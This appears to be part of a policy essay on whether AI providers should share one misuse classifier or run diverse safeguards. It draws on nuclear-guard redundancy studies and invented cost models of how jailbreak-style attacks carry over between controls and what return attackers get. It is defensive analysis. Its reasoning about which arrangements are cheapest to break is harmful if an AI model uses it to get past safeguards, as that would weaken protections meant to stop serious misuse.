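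Different controls can take longer to repair than a shared one. If each of ten providers independently has a 90% chance of fixing its classifier within a week, the chance that all ten will do so is only 35%, compared with 90% for a single shared classifier. Providers also have to learn about the attack first. The OECD warns that countries' different rules on classifying incidents and sharing information can delay a joint response, and that some incidents may not have to be reported under any rule.

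### Who is responsible?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why adding them could make the sites less secure.

First, an added component can cause the whole system to fail. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, an added guard might be working for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance.

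The second is that people may do less when they know that others are checking too, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers helped the mistake get through, though one crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have caught it.

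Third, people who feel safer may take more risks. An AI company might release a more dangerous model because it has four safeguards, even if all four would miss the same attacks.

People who maintain one control can neglect it because they expect another to catch what it misses. Suppose a team learns that its classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, but puts off the repair because another team's monitor should catch them. If the second team relies on the classifier in the same way, neither team fixes its control. A provider could reduce this risk by making one team responsible for whatever gets past all the controls. Sharing a control doesn't avoid the problem, since a company that runs a prescribed classifier can blame the regulator when the classifier fails.

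*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases where each additional guard lowers it by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack if the guards act independently.

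| Guards | Lose 15 percentage points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data showing which column is closest to reality, and suggested collecting some from mock attacks. Larger forces might even make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Bunn also pointed out that Sagan was giving a warning, not advising against more guards.

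Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three effects in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two. Insiders could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking both wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. But the simulation took its assumptions from Sagan, so it can't show how strong these effects are at a real site.

### One budget, four controls

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) pointed out that diversity is commonly believed to improve security, but nobody had properly measured whether it does, even though that evidence is needed to justify its costs. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

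Suppose that defenders split a fixed budget equally among K controls, and each control protects the same number of targets. An attacker who breaks one control can reach every target behind it. The attack also has a chance t of working on each of the other controls. On average, one bypass therefore exposes this share of all targets:

1/K + t(1 − 1/K)

The earlier attacker expects to gain $5 from each of 100,000 targets. A shared control that costs defenders $4 million costs $100,000 to break, so the attacker gets back $5 for every dollar spent. If the defenders instead split the $4 million equally among four controls, and the cost of breaking a control rises with the square root of the money spent on it, each $1 million control costs half as much to break, or $50,000.

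If 20% of attacks carry over from one control to another, one bypass exposes 40% of targets. The attacker gains $200,000, or $4 for each dollar spent, which is 0.8 times the return from attacking the shared control. If 50% carry over, one bypass exposes 62.5% of targets, and the return is 1.25 times that from the shared control. Shared and diverse controls give the attacker the same return when a third of attacks carry over.

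| Arrangement | Defenders spend | Cost to break one control | Attacker's return if 20% carry over | Attacker's return if 50% carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared control | $4 million | $100,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Four controls that split one budget | $4 million | $50,000 | $4.00 | $6.25 |
| Four controls with a full budget each | $16 million | $100,000 | $2.00 | $3.13 |
| One shared control with four budgets | $16 million | $200,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

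If each provider funds a full budget, four controls give the attacker a lower return than the original shared control unless every attack carries over. But the defenders spend four times as much, and if they put all $16 million into one shared control instead, the break-even point is again one third. The case for diversity with separate full budgets is therefore stronger if the providers would never have pooled the money.

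For other numbers of controls, K, the break-even value of t is 1/(1 + √K), and the attacker's return is lowest when K is (1 − t)/t. That means four controls when t is 20% and nine when it is 10%. When t is above about 41%, even two controls give the attacker a better return than one. In experiments on AI systems, transfer rates have ranged from under 4% to over 80%, depending on the attack and the systems, so there is no single best number of controls.

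The result also depends on the assumption that the cost of breaking a control rises with the square root of spending. If the cost is proportional to spending instead, each of the four controls costs only $25,000 to break. The attacker's return is then $8 per dollar if 20% of attacks carry over and $5 if none do. In this case, splitting the budget can't lower the attacker's return, although it reduces the number of targets that one bypass exposes on average. Some bypasses may still expose every target. If one attack in five works on all four controls and the others work on only one, a bypass exposes 40% of targets on average, but one in five exposes them all.

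Nobody knows how the cost of breaking an AI safeguard rises with the money spent on building it. In FAR.AI's tests, the strongest safeguards cost at least 245 times as much to break as the weakest, and it seems unlikely that their developers spent 245 times as much on them. If the cost of breaking a safeguard can rise faster than spending, at least at first, small providers would do better to pool their money than to build several weak classifiers.

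Testing costs also favour sharing. Suppose each control needs a $250,000 assessment, similar to what the American states paid. That leaves $750,000 to spend on protection for each of four separate controls, or $3.75 million for a single shared one. The break-even rate of transfer then falls from 33% to about 26%.

A terrorist who needs only one success cares about the cost of breaking the cheapest control, not the return per dollar. Splitting a fixed budget between different controls halves that cost, from $100,000 to $50,000, even if an attack on one control doesn't work on another. In this example, diversity helps against someone who profits from many targets but makes the terrorist's task easier.

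### Designs in between

Regulators can get some of the benefits of diversity without asking every provider to build a complete set of different safeguards. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Design | Main cost | Failure it addresses | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test, free choice of control | Writing, running and renewing the test | A provider with weak safeguards, or results that nobody can compare | Companies tune their models to the test |
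| Shared incident reports, separate defences | Staff time and protecting sensitive details | Attackers reusing a known method at other providers | The first attack, before anyone reports it |
| Shared minimum control plus one of a different kind | A second control and more false refusals | An attack that defeats the shared control | An attack that gets past both |
| Tested reserve | A second control and enough computing power to run it | A flaw that takes a long time to repair | Harm before anyone notices the flaw |

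A common test adds the least cost for providers that already have good safeguards. It saves the most when several regulators accept the same result. Singapore and South Korea, for example, recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for consumer smart products. Companies operating across the EU can face up to 27 national versions of one cybersecurity directive, according to Evans and Noro, whose work Microsoft supported. If five regulators each required a $250,000 assessment of an AI model, accepting one another's results would save its developer $1 million, but all five regulators would then rely on the same assessor, who might miss something.

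Sharing incident reports can make separate defences more valuable. Suppose half of attacks would carry over to other providers, but warnings arrive in time to block half of those. The effective carry-over rate falls to 25%, which is below the break-even point for four controls. The reports need to be quick to write, but in the EU a company may have to report the same incident under three laws. They also need to be detailed enough to help defenders without giving attackers instructions if they leak.

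A second control is most useful when it doesn't depend on the same judgment as the first. For example, if identity checks turn away half of all misusers, they can still do so after someone defeats the classifier, though they also burden honest customers.

A reserve only helps if it works when the provider needs it. Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about computer systems, gives four conditions for redundancy to be worthwhile. The added complexity mustn't cause more failures than the redundancy prevents. The system must also be able to run with some parts not working, reliably detect which parts are working, and return to normal afterwards.

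Detection is probably the hardest condition for an AI provider to meet, because a classifier that misses a harmful request raises no alarm. If the reserve normally checks only 1% of requests to look for such misses, running it on every request would take 100 times as much computing power. The provider would have to keep that capacity available or limit the service during the repair.

A reserve classifier causes fewer false refusals than a second classifier that runs all the time. If the second classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of ten million harmless requests a day, it would block about 3.65 million in a year. Using it only during an 18-day repair like Claude Fable 5's would reduce that to 180,000. For biological weapons, a permanent second classifier may be worth the extra refusals, since a single attack that gets through before anyone notices a flaw in the first could kill many people.
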